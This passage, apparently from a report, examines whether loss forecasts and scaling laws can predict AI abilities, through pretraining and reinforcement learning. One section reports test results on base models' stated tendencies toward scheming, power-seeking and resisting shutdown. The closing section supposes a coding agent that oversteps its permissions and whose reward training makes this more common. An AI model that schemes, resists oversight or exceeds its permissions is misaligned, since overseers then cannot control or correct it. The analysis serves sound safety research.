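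Howe first examined checkpoints from five suites of Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. After about 1 billion training tokens, the precursor had already grown to roughly ten times its starting level, but repeating a random sequence barely improved the models' predictions. At the next checkpoint, repetition improved them by 9.7 nats per token.

For comparison, Howe set an alarm to go off when the loss fell below a threshold, and chose the best threshold in hindsight. The precursor gave earlier warning than the loss in four of the five suites, with a lead of one to eight checkpoints. Both signals did better than in Howe's registered prediction, and the loss gave one checkpoint of genuine warning.

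All five suites gained the ability at about the same point, 2.1 billion tokens, probably because they shared the relevant training settings. This meant they could not be used to test whether the method predicts differences between runs, so Howe trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random starts, and 15 in which induction heads could not form. The precursor typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15 per cent of the run. The loss threshold predicted the order in which the 30 models would gain the ability as well as the precursor did, but it typically gave only 50 steps of warning, so in effect it detected the change as it was happening.

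The precursor also gave false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which information about the preceding token was useful for other reasons, and used it to train ten models that could not form induction heads. An alarm based on the precursor alone went off for all ten. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well removed these false alarms.

This is a good but limited reply to the claim that sudden changes can't be foreseen. It comes from one author and concerns one simple ability in small models, and Howe's own public repository is the only record of the preregistration. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A frontier developer also trains only one model at full scale, so it can't check for false alarms against comparable runs in which the ability was blocked. The warning arrives during training, whereas a loss forecast is available before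 training starts. Still, when researchers know how an ability works, measuring its parts can give much more notice than measuring the loss.

### Comparing 255 models on different kinds of text

The studies above follow models through training, but a loss forecast compares finished models of different sizes. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made that comparison for particular kinds of text. They trained 255 models as part of the Marin project, 85 on each of three collections:

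- CommonPile, which contains public-domain and openly licensed text
- DCLM Baseline, which contains filtered web pages
- Nemotron-CC, which combines web pages with passages that a model has rephrased

Training each model took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. At each compute budget, the researchers tried different combinations of model size and amount of text, and used the best one to fit their curves. They released all the models.

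To see whether one kind of text improves faster than another, they start from a simple scaling law for each, E(F) = αF^(−β), where E is the loss and F the compute. Dividing one law by the other gives

G(F) = E₁(F)/E₀(F) = γF^Δβ, where Δβ = β₀ − β₁

Here E₀ is the loss on a baseline, such as American English, and E₁ is the loss on the text being compared with it. The constant γ sets the general size of the gap. The gap widens if Δβ is positive, because the loss on the compared text falls more slowly, and narrows if Δβ is negative.

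As an invented example, suppose β₀ is 0.10, β₁ is 0.08, and a small model's loss is 10 per cent higher on the second kind of text than on the baseline. With 100 times the compute, the loss falls by 37 per cent on the baseline but only 31 per cent on the second kind, so the gap grows from 10 to 21 per cent.

The formula has no term for irreducible loss. Some text is harder to predict than other text however good the model is, so a real gap may level off where the formula predicts it will grow or shrink forever.

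### Academic subjects and regional Englishes

Held and colleagues first compared the loss on correct answers across four groups of subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU. The gaps between groups narrowed as the budget grew. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, the loss fell from 2.45 at the smallest budget to 1.56 at the largest in science and mathematics, and from 3.16 to 1.61 in the humanities, so the gap shrank from 0.71 to 0.05. For models trained on CommonPile, every other group began well behind science and mathematics and ended within 5 per cent of it. The humanities caught up least in models trained on DCLM Baseline, ending about 12 per cent behind.

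On this test, the overall figure became less misleading as the models grew. A developer could reasonably cite the result as evidence that models' knowledge becomes more even as they get larger.

Regional varieties of English behaved differently. The researchers used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from different countries in a consistent way. Predictions improved for every variety, but the gaps with American English changed as follows:

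| Variety | Change in gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | Stayed the same or narrowed by up to 0.1 |
| Nigeria | Widened by 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Sri Lanka | Widened by 0.5 to 0.9 |

Small models trained on DCLM Baseline predicted Sri Lankan English better, relative to American English, than they predicted Canadian English. The order reversed at about 3 × 10¹⁹ training operations, so someone who tested only the small models would have been wrong about which variety the larger ones would predict worse.

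The likely reason is the amount of training text from each country. Varieties from countries with more English speakers online when the corpus was collected improved faster, with a correlation of at least 0.82 across ten varieties in each of the three collections. The number of speakers online is only an estimate of how much text each country contributed.

Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Making the models larger shifted the gaps much as before. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more text improved its predictions for every variety but left the gaps almost unchanged. A larger model and a smaller one trained on more text could therefore have the same average loss but differ in how well they predict Nigerian English.

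### Written questions about risky behaviour

The study's third comparison is the closest to a safety claim. It used a set of tests that a language model had written for Anthropic, covering 154 behaviours. The researchers sorted 28 of these into five groups:

- self-improvement, such as wanting more computing power or more capabilities
- influence, such as wanting wealth, popularity or powerful positions
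- self-replication, such as wanting to build other AIs with the same goals
- scheming, such as being willing to deceive users or gain power discreetly
- incorrigibility, such as resisting shutdown or human oversight

They measured the average probability that a model gave to the answer matching the risky behaviour. As compute increased, this probability rose for self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming and incorrigibility it mostly stayed flat or fell:

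| Training text | Scheming, change per tenfold compute | Incorrigibility, change per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 percentage points | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that larger scale makes risks linked to capability and influence more likely by default, but that adversarial risks do not seem to emerge in pretraining. A single loss figure would not have shown this difference, which is a reason not to rely on one.

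It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the models were. The average probabilities all lay between about 49 and 53 per cent, and a model guessing between two answers would average 50. The largest change in the table is less than one percentage point over the full hundredfold range of compute. A small rise may also mean that larger models understand the questions a little better.

Giving a slightly higher probability to "yes" when asked whether it wants more influence is also different from a model trying to gain influence. These were base models without tools, and Held and colleagues leave the effects of post-training to future work. The largest of them used a thousandth of the compute of Delphi's largest model and about one five-millionth of what xAI is estimated to have used for Grok 4. A developer could not cite the flat results for scheming as evidence that a frontier model will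 not scheme.

The relative results also need care, because the researchers used self-improvement as the baseline. With CommonPile, the probability of scheming answers did not change, but it fell relative to the baseline because the baseline rose. The groups are also averages. The self-improvement group combines wanting more capabilities with wanting to become more intelligent against the wishes of one's creators, which is far more worrying. Grouping the behaviours reduced noise, but it could also have hidden a change in any one of them.

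### What losses by domain can and cannot fix

Developers could report the loss separately for each domain of text, such as a field of research or a programming language. Paloma does this for 546 domains. Held and colleagues found that losses for separate subjects and regions follow their own scaling laws, so developers could also forecast them. For example, a developer could publish a forecast of its next model's loss on virology papers, then report the actual loss.

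Dividing up the text by domain would help most with abilities concentrated in one domain. In the earlier example, an ability affects one token in 100,000. If all the affected tokens are in one of 546 equal domains, they make up about one in 183 of that domain's tokens, and an improvement of 5 nats on each lowers the domain's loss by 0.027 nats. That is nearly seven times an error of 0.004 nats, so the developer would probably notice it. But if the affected tokens are spread evenly over all the domains, the loss in each one falls by only 0.00005 nats, and dividing up the text doesn't help. The developer also has to think of the right domain beforehand.

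A domain's loss can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Magnusson and colleagues tested a model on two overlapping collections of academic papers that different projects had prepared. Its loss was about 2.6 nats on one and 12.9 on the other. The second loss is worse than the 10.8 nats the model would have scored by assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Differences in how the projects processed the text are a more likely explanation for the gap than differences in how well the model understood such similar papers.

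Magnusson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model that fits a domain's text better is also more skilled in that domain. Most of the tokens in a virology paper are common words, references and standard phrases, and a model can get better at predicting all of these without learning how to carry out an experiment. A developer has to test the model on that task to find out whether it has learned it.

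## Forty-six tasks re-examined: from predicted loss to predicted abilities

Developers could reasonably reply that, although the average loss hides particular abilities, they can convert a loss forecast into a predicted score on a test of a given ability. OpenAI forecast HumanEval results directly from compute, but several later groups have first predicted loss from compute and then predicted scores from loss. If the second step is reliable, an accurate loss forecast also provides a forecast of abilities.

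### Llama 3 and a science test

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used two steps to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

Meta first trained small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. For the best model at each budget, it measured the loss on the correct answers to the test questions. It then fitted a line relating this loss to training compute and extended it to the large model's budget.

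In the second step, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, relating the loss on the correct answers to the share of questions a model gets right. A sigmoid suits test scores because they start at the level of guessing, rise, and then level off. Meta fitted it to the small models and to its older Llama 2 models, some of which had used far more compute and so provided data at lower losses.

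The large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. Meta says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the large model's final score, which is good evidence that a developer can forecast an ordinary test score across a wide gap in compute.

However, Meta measured the loss on the test's own answers rather than on general text, so it needed the test in advance. It also had older models to show how scores rise. A developer who has only a forecast of the loss on general text has neither the test nor the older models.

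### A good forecast of an average

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did start from general text. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. To convert a model's loss L into the share of questions it gets wrong, they used

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the smaller models. As an invented example, let ε be 0.80, k be 3 and γ be 1. A model with a loss of 3.0 then gets 65 per cent of questions wrong, and a model with a loss of 2.3 gets 50 per cent wrong. If the loss forecast is 0.01 nats too high at that point, the predicted share of wrong answers is only 0.3 percentage points too high. With a curve like this, loss forecasts are already accurate enough, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the curve is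 right.

Gadre and colleagues tested the method on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to six smaller models, which together took about a twentieth of the compute, and predicted the large model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Single tasks were much harder to predict. The table gives the error of each prediction as a percentage of the true value, for models trained on each of the three collections:

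| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions, LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag asks which ending best fits a description. An error of 80 per cent is very large, because if a model actually got 30 per cent of the questions wrong, the prediction would be off by 24 percentage points.

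The average is easier to predict because forecasts that are too high for some tasks cancel forecasts that are too low for others. If the forecasts for 17 tasks were each off by about 6 points, and the errors were independent, their average would typically be off by only 6/√17, or about 1.5 points. Averaging over tasks therefore has the same drawback as averaging over tokens, because it makes the forecast of the average more accurate, while a safety claim is usually about one ability.

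Gadre and colleagues chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one small model, with 154 million parameters, scored 10 points or more above guessing. They wanted to avoid measuring noise, and they report that adding tasks near the level of guessing does not invalidate their results. But their rule would exclude a task that tests a dangerous ability small models lack.

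The forecast of average error also depended on the largest of the six models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without it, the forecast's relative error for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. If the true average error was 50 per cent, the forecast would be off by about 5 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss to within 0.7 per cent with about a tenth of the compute they needed to forecast task scores.

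### The 46 tasks one at a time

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the full set of 46 and looked at each task separately. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, scores improved smoothly with the loss and fitted the expected kind of curve. The other 28 tasks followed five irregular patterns:

- inverse, where scores got worse as the loss improved
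- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction along the way
- noisy, where scores improved but too erratically to follow a clear curve
- trendless, where scores showed no clear relation to the loss
- breakthrough, where scores stayed low and then rose steeply

The 39 per cent comes from one collection of tasks and from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so it doesn't estimate how many abilities are predictable in general. Some tasks may have looked trendless only because none of these models could do them. A developer could also fit a sigmoid to a breakthrough task once enough models were past the steep part. Still, the result means that a developer can't assume a new task will follow the usual curve, and needs scores on that task from a range of models to check.

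Even for a single task, the pattern can depend on how researchers run the test. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with DataDecide, a set of openly released models that other researchers had tested on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first set of results but improved cleanly in the DataDecide results. The two versions of the test differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend, but only because their losses were too close together to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task from their analysis because an earlier version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

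The choice of text for measuring the loss matters too. A developer who wants to know which of two training collections is better can compare the scores of models with equal loss, but the models have different training data, so it has to measure their losses on some common text. Lourie and colleagues did this for models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and on RedPajama, a broader collection. They measured the loss first on C4's own held-out text and then on samples of code in 100 programming languages:

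| Test | Better training text, by loss on C4 | Better training text, by loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama | C4 |

Both columns use the same models and test scores. The results probably differ because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 has to be good at language in general to predict code as well as one trained on a lot of it, so matching models by their loss on code compares strong C4 models with weaker RedPajama ones. A developer therefore can't convert a loss into a test score without specifying the text used to measure it. OpenAI's published forecast for GPT-4, for example, was of its loss on code.

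Lourie and colleagues point out that their data come from two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. Training neural networks was once notoriously hard and is now routine, and the researchers think better methods could improve task forecasts too.

### Why the wrong answers matter

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. A model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its score depends on the probabilities of all the options, while the loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability.

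Consider a question with three options, of which A is correct:

| Option | Probability from smaller model | Probability from larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Any other text | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both models have a loss of −ln 0.30, or 1.20 nats, on the correct answer. The smaller model answers A, which is correct, but the larger one answers B. A developer could forecast the loss on the correct answer perfectly and still fail to predict that the model's answer changes. The correct answer is certain to be chosen only if its probability is above one half, which means a loss below 0.69 nats.

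Schaeffer and colleagues examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores tracked their training compute. On ARC Challenge, the benchmark that Meta forecast, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when they scored models by the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Only 40 per cent did when they used the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. The correlation was weaker still when they marked each answer right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

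Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such quirks don't cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the result on a question without an offsetting change elsewhere. Meta's forecast for the whole of ARC Challenge was still close to the actual score. This may be because Meta fitted its sigmoid to actual scores, which already included the usual effect of the wrong answers. A forecast made this way would go wrong if that effect were different in the new model.

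Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question. They found some hope for this approach, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether anyone can forecast that probability accurately enough.

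### When equal loss means equal scores

There is strong evidence that loss and ability are correlated when the training data stay the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture. They then tested the models on 12 sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading, common sense, exams and mathematics.

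The researchers tracked three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through training on up to 3 trillion tokens. When they plotted test scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for longer scored about the same as a larger model with the same loss at an earlier stage of training. On general-knowledge questions and on HellaSwag, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a rise in score. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch with a different combination of model size and amount of training text, gave the same result. Published curves for Meta's first LLaMA models mostly agreed.

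This is good support for the second condition in the first section's example, that the loss determines which abilities a base model has. It is also a reason to measure progress by loss rather than by model size or compute, since two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training.

But Du and colleagues also found sudden changes on four of the 12 tests: MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and mathematics word problems in English and Chinese. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise. Critics of earlier claims about sudden abilities had argued that the way of scoring caused such jumps, so Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability of the correct choice. They still found no real improvement while the loss was above that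 level.

All 28 additional models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, scored close to chance on these four tests. Someone with only those models could have fitted a scaling law and forecast a larger model's loss, but would have had no rising scores from which to forecast its mathematical ability.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Du and colleagues define emergence by loss rather than size, but reach the same conclusion. They add that further thresholds may or may not exist beyond the scale of current models.

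So the finding is most useful for comparing models at losses that developers have already reached. If an existing model has a loss of 2.0, another model trained on the same data to the same loss will probably have similar abilities. But if a developer forecasts that its next model will reach a lower loss than any before it, no existing model can serve as a comparison.

### New models and new data

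Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated which parts of a training recipe affect the link between loss and ability. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and related the loss on a task's correct answers to the loss on general text with the formula

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

where K and κ are constants and the two E terms are irreducible losses. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether the curve moved.

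Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, hardly moved the curve. Neither did changing the model's size, the length of text it processes at once, or the settings of the training method. Changing how text is divided into tokens usually made only a small difference. But changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform very similarly on tests.

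This confirms the main result of Du and colleagues over a wider range of recipes. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not the share of questions answered correctly, so their curves leave out the effect of the wrong answers. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the formula as closely as it did on other tests. The losses can therefore fit the formula closely even when the model can't do the task.

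Requiring the data to stay the same is a serious limitation, because developers often change the data between models. Meta attributes Llama 3's gains over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to more training. It tested many data mixtures on small models before choosing one with about 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages.

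Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's last three models had losses of 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 on general text and scored 30, 35 and 40 per cent on a virology test. The developer correctly forecasts a loss of 1.9 for the next model and extends the trend to predict a score of 45 per cent. But it has also tripled the number of biology papers in the training data, so the earlier relationship between loss and score no longer holds, and the new model scores 65 per cent.

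The developer can reduce this problem by training a new series of small models on the new data, as Meta did for the first step of its forecast. This takes little compute compared with the full training run. It helps less with abilities that the small models lack, and small models may also respond to new data differently from large ones. When Meta added training problems from two mathematics tests at the end of training, its 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24 per cent on one and 6.4 per cent on the other. The gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible, so a forecast based only on the small model's gains would have been too high.

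### Predicting a task from its own early scores

More recent work suggests that a model's earlier scores on a task predict its later scores better than the loss does. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how other models' scores would change during training. Its inputs are a model's scores on the task so far and the unaveraged probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. They trained NeuNeu on records of 144 training runs from DataDecide, for models with up to a billion parameters.

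NeuNeu was then tested on runs that were not in its training data. After the first fifth of a run, it predicted the scores for the remaining four-fifths with an average error of 1.99 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 points for a conventional S-shaped curve from loss to score.

Hu and colleagues gave the conventional curve the true loss at each later point, which amounts to a perfect loss forecast. Its errors therefore show how much can go wrong in the second step alone. The table compares it with two versions of the neural predictor and with simply guessing each task's average score in the earlier runs. The figures are average errors in percentage points:

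| Test | Guessing the average | Curve from true loss | Early scores only | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

On BoolQ and MMLU, predicting performance from the true loss was hardly better than guessing the average performance. About 90 per cent of NeuNeu's overall advantage over the curve came from using early scores in a flexible model, and the rest came from the separate token probabilities. A version that used the average over tokens instead did no better than one with early scores alone, which is direct evidence that averaging discards information about abilities.

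NeuNeu also worked on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its training. It predicts a range as well as a single figure for each score, and 77.6 per cent of actual scores fell within ranges meant to contain 80 per cent. The conventional curves' errors were about four times as large on two unfamiliar types of model, Pythia and one other, as on new runs of the DataDecide recipe.

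A developer could use a predictor like this to decide whether to continue a training run, but it is less useful for deciding whether to start one, because it needs scores from the first fifth of the run. Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks, which are much easier to score than a long attempt to break into a computer network. If an ability appears late in training, the early scores may be no better than guessing, and so of little use for prediction.

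### From test scores to dangerous abilities

To fit an S-shaped curve, a developer needs models that are already part of the way up it. Suppose two small models have losses of 1.2 and 1.1 on the correct answers to a four-option test and score 26 and 28 per cent, where guessing gives 25. One such curve through these points levels off at 95 per cent and predicts a score of 81 per cent for a model with a loss of 0.7. Another fits the points equally well but levels off at 60 per cent and predicts 57 per cent. The scores are also uncertain. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score near 25 per cent by about 1.4 points, so the rise from 26 to 28 per cent may be due to chance.

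Most dangerous abilities lack the long series of rising scores needed to fit such a curve, because small models rarely show these abilities and laboratory tests are expensive to repeat. Meta, Gadre and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues forecast scores on ordinary benchmarks, such as science questions and reading comprehension, so their record is at best indirect evidence of how well anyone can forecast scores on dangerous-capability tests.

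The method is most promising for the parts of a dangerous ability that developers can test easily, such as factual knowledge of virology or short hacking exercises. If several generations of models have done progressively better on such a test, a developer could fit a curve directly to their scores and register a forecast for the next model. The developer would still have to show that the test represents the real danger.

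An inability claim needs a forecast that the score will stay low, and the method is weakest at making such forecasts. One would expect a series of scores at the level of guessing whether the next model will lack the ability or is about to cross a threshold like the one Du and colleagues found. If a flat series is 95 per cent likely in the first case and 90 per cent likely in the second, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, however accurately the developer can forecast the loss.

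When scores on a task are rising, forecasts can warn a developer that a dangerous ability is approaching, even if they can't support a claim that it will be absent. If the developer's last three models scored 30, 40 and 50 per cent on a hacking test, it has good reason to expect a higher score from the next one and to prepare safeguards before training it.

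## Delphi's mathematics training and GPT-6.1 Astra: what changes after pretraining

Most of the forecasts in the previous section concerned base models, but a safety claim has to cover the released system, including its later training, instructions and tools. Buhl and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) and adding safeguards as part of developing a system.

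Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that the model learns from text it has written itself, with the aim of raising a reward, rather than by predicting a fixed body of text. A scaling law for the loss has no term for that reward.

Reinforcement learning has often used little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. That is well within the margin of about a tenth that Buhl and colleagues sketched for later training. But Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on the earlier o1. A tenfold increase in DeepSeek's share would bring it to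 37.5 per cent, which is well outside the margin.

### Teaching Delphi competition mathematics

Will Held of the Marin project took the largest Delphi model, whose loss Marin had forecast closely, and trained it by reinforcement learning on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model card for the resulting model, *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math*, describes the procedure.

The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those whose final answer was correct. The training method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward with the average for all eight. If one solution is right, the average reward is 1/8, so the right one is 7/8 above the average and each wrong one is 1/8 below it. Training then makes the right solution more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A small penalty discourages large changes from the base model.

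If all eight solutions are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This would happen in about 72 per cent of groups if each attempt had a 4 per cent chance of success, but in only 6 per cent if the chance were 29 per cent. A weak model therefore has little to learn from at first and much more once it begins to improve.

Over 160 training steps, the average reward on the training problems rose from about 4 per cent to about 29 per cent.

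Held had to help the base model earn more than negligible reward. A base model needs demonstrations, so Held put three worked examples before every problem. Held also lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, from the recipe's usual 1.0 to 0.5, because the reward collapsed at higher values. The starting figure of 4 per cent therefore depends on the prompt and temperature used.

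The final 29 per cent is a training reward, and the card gives no score on problems the model had not seen. By the end, the model had been through the training problems 20 times, so it may have memorised some answers. Part of the gain may also come from how the model presents its answers, since the program credits only answers in the required format and the model learned to give one answer and stop.

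Held claims only "genuine but narrow competence" for the model. It is reliable when a problem needs one known formula, but it tends to invent a relation when it has to combine several quantities. Even one of the card's examples of a problem the model can solve, finding the area of a pyramid's faces, has the same form as a worked example in the prompt.

### What the loss forecast could have told anyone

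Marin's forecasts did give some information about mathematics, because they included scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Marin predicts test scores in two steps, much as Meta did for Llama 3. It uses a scaling law to predict the probabilities of the correct answers, then converts these to scores with an S-shaped curve, but it fits that curve to other developers' models. Marin fits the scaling law to probabilities because they improve smoothly even below about 10²¹ training operations, where scores stay near chance.

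Someone with these forecasts could probably have guessed that the base model would be weak at competition problems and that reinforcement learning would therefore start slowly. But the forecasts gave no basis for predicting how far the reward would rise.

The base model and the mathematics model come from the same pretraining run, so the same loss forecast applies to both. The forecast would be the same whether a system built from that run scored 4 per cent or 29 per cent, so its Kemeny–Oppenheim measure as evidence for one score over the other is zero. A developer who cites a base model's score of 4 per cent as evidence that a system built from it lacks some ability has to allow for a rise of this size.

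### Whether the base model already had the ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out those it already had. The answer affects how much a developer can learn by testing the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems. They measured how often each model solved a problem on the first attempt and how many problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

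The most common result was that the first figure rose and the second fell, especially in mathematics. The trained model did more reliably what the base model could already do sometimes, and lost some problems that the base model had solved only rarely. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, however, both figures rose for the Qwen model:

| BoxNet | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at first attempt | 3.8% | 9.9% |
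| Solved within 1,024 attempts | 34% | 51% |

So at least a third of the problems the trained model could solve were ones the base model had failed 1,024 times. A developer who sampled the base model that many times to look for hidden abilities would have missed these.

The base model may still have been able to solve these problems very occasionally. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 16 solutions from the base model with those in 16 from the trained model. About 13 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that the base model had not used on the same question. Sixteen solutions are too few to show that a strategy is new, and Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified model that training could produce all these changes by shifting weight among existing strategies. Whether the strategies are new makes little difference to a safety claim,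 because an ability that appears once in 100,000 attempts before training and once in ten afterwards is new for most users.

### Forecasting the reward

Developers can forecast some effects of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues fit the average reward R, after an amount of compute C, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting reward, A is the ceiling the reward approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.60, B is 1 and M is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). The reward is then 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.53 after 50,000 and 0.56 after 100,000.

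To test the method, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to its results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results stayed close to the curve. The match was similar for a larger mixture-of-experts model, whose curve they extended from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. They measured the reward on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each, whereas Delphi's 29 per cent is not a held-out result. From three repeats of the recipe, they estimated an error margin of ±0.02 on the curve's ceiling.

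These forecasts are good, but they span only a factor of two or three in compute, compared with 300 for Delphi's loss and 10,000 for GPT-4's. They also predict the rest of a run from its beginning, for one model and one set of training data, so a developer has to complete the first half of the training before it can forecast the second. By then the curve may be nearly flat. In the invented example, assuming that the reward stops rising at 50,000 GPU-hours gives an error of only 3 percentage points at 100,000.

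The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led with small amounts of compute fell behind with larger amounts. The work took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, much of it spent finding out which recipes behave predictably.

Cheng and colleagues tested reward forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts held up well for mathematics and for the average across all tests. They were less reliable for coding and planning, even when the training data included some coding problems. Khatri and colleagues had better results with code, but they measured the reward on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, while Cheng and colleagues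 used separate tests.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a second formula, in which the reward rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles and never levels off. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the second formula, while the run that included code levelled off. According to their theory, both formulas approximate the same process over a short range, so a close fit to the early steps can't show which one will hold later.

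### What an average reward leaves out

The reward in these experiments is the share of problems that a model solves. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches (fewer problems in each training step), scores on separate tests stopped improving early, although the reward on held-out problems kept rising. They found that the two usually moved together, but they left a full study of how the gains carry over to other tests for future work, along with the study of systems that act over many steps.

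Cheng and colleagues found that the same mathematics training moved the Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A developer could forecast the reward correctly for both models and still not know which would get worse at other tasks.

A reward for the right answer also does not depend on how the model got there. This matters more for agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Suppose two versions of a coding agent each finish 60 per cent of their tasks. The first asks for permission whenever it should, and the second goes beyond its permissions in one task out of fifty. If the reward is 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, both earn an average of 0.60. If overstepping helps the agent finish, further training will tend to make it more common while the average reward rises.

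The developer could also count such violations during training and fit a curve to them. But it would have to decide beforehand what counts as a violation, and rare violations take many trials to find. A test of 100 tasks would have about a 13 per cent chance of finding no violations by the second agent.

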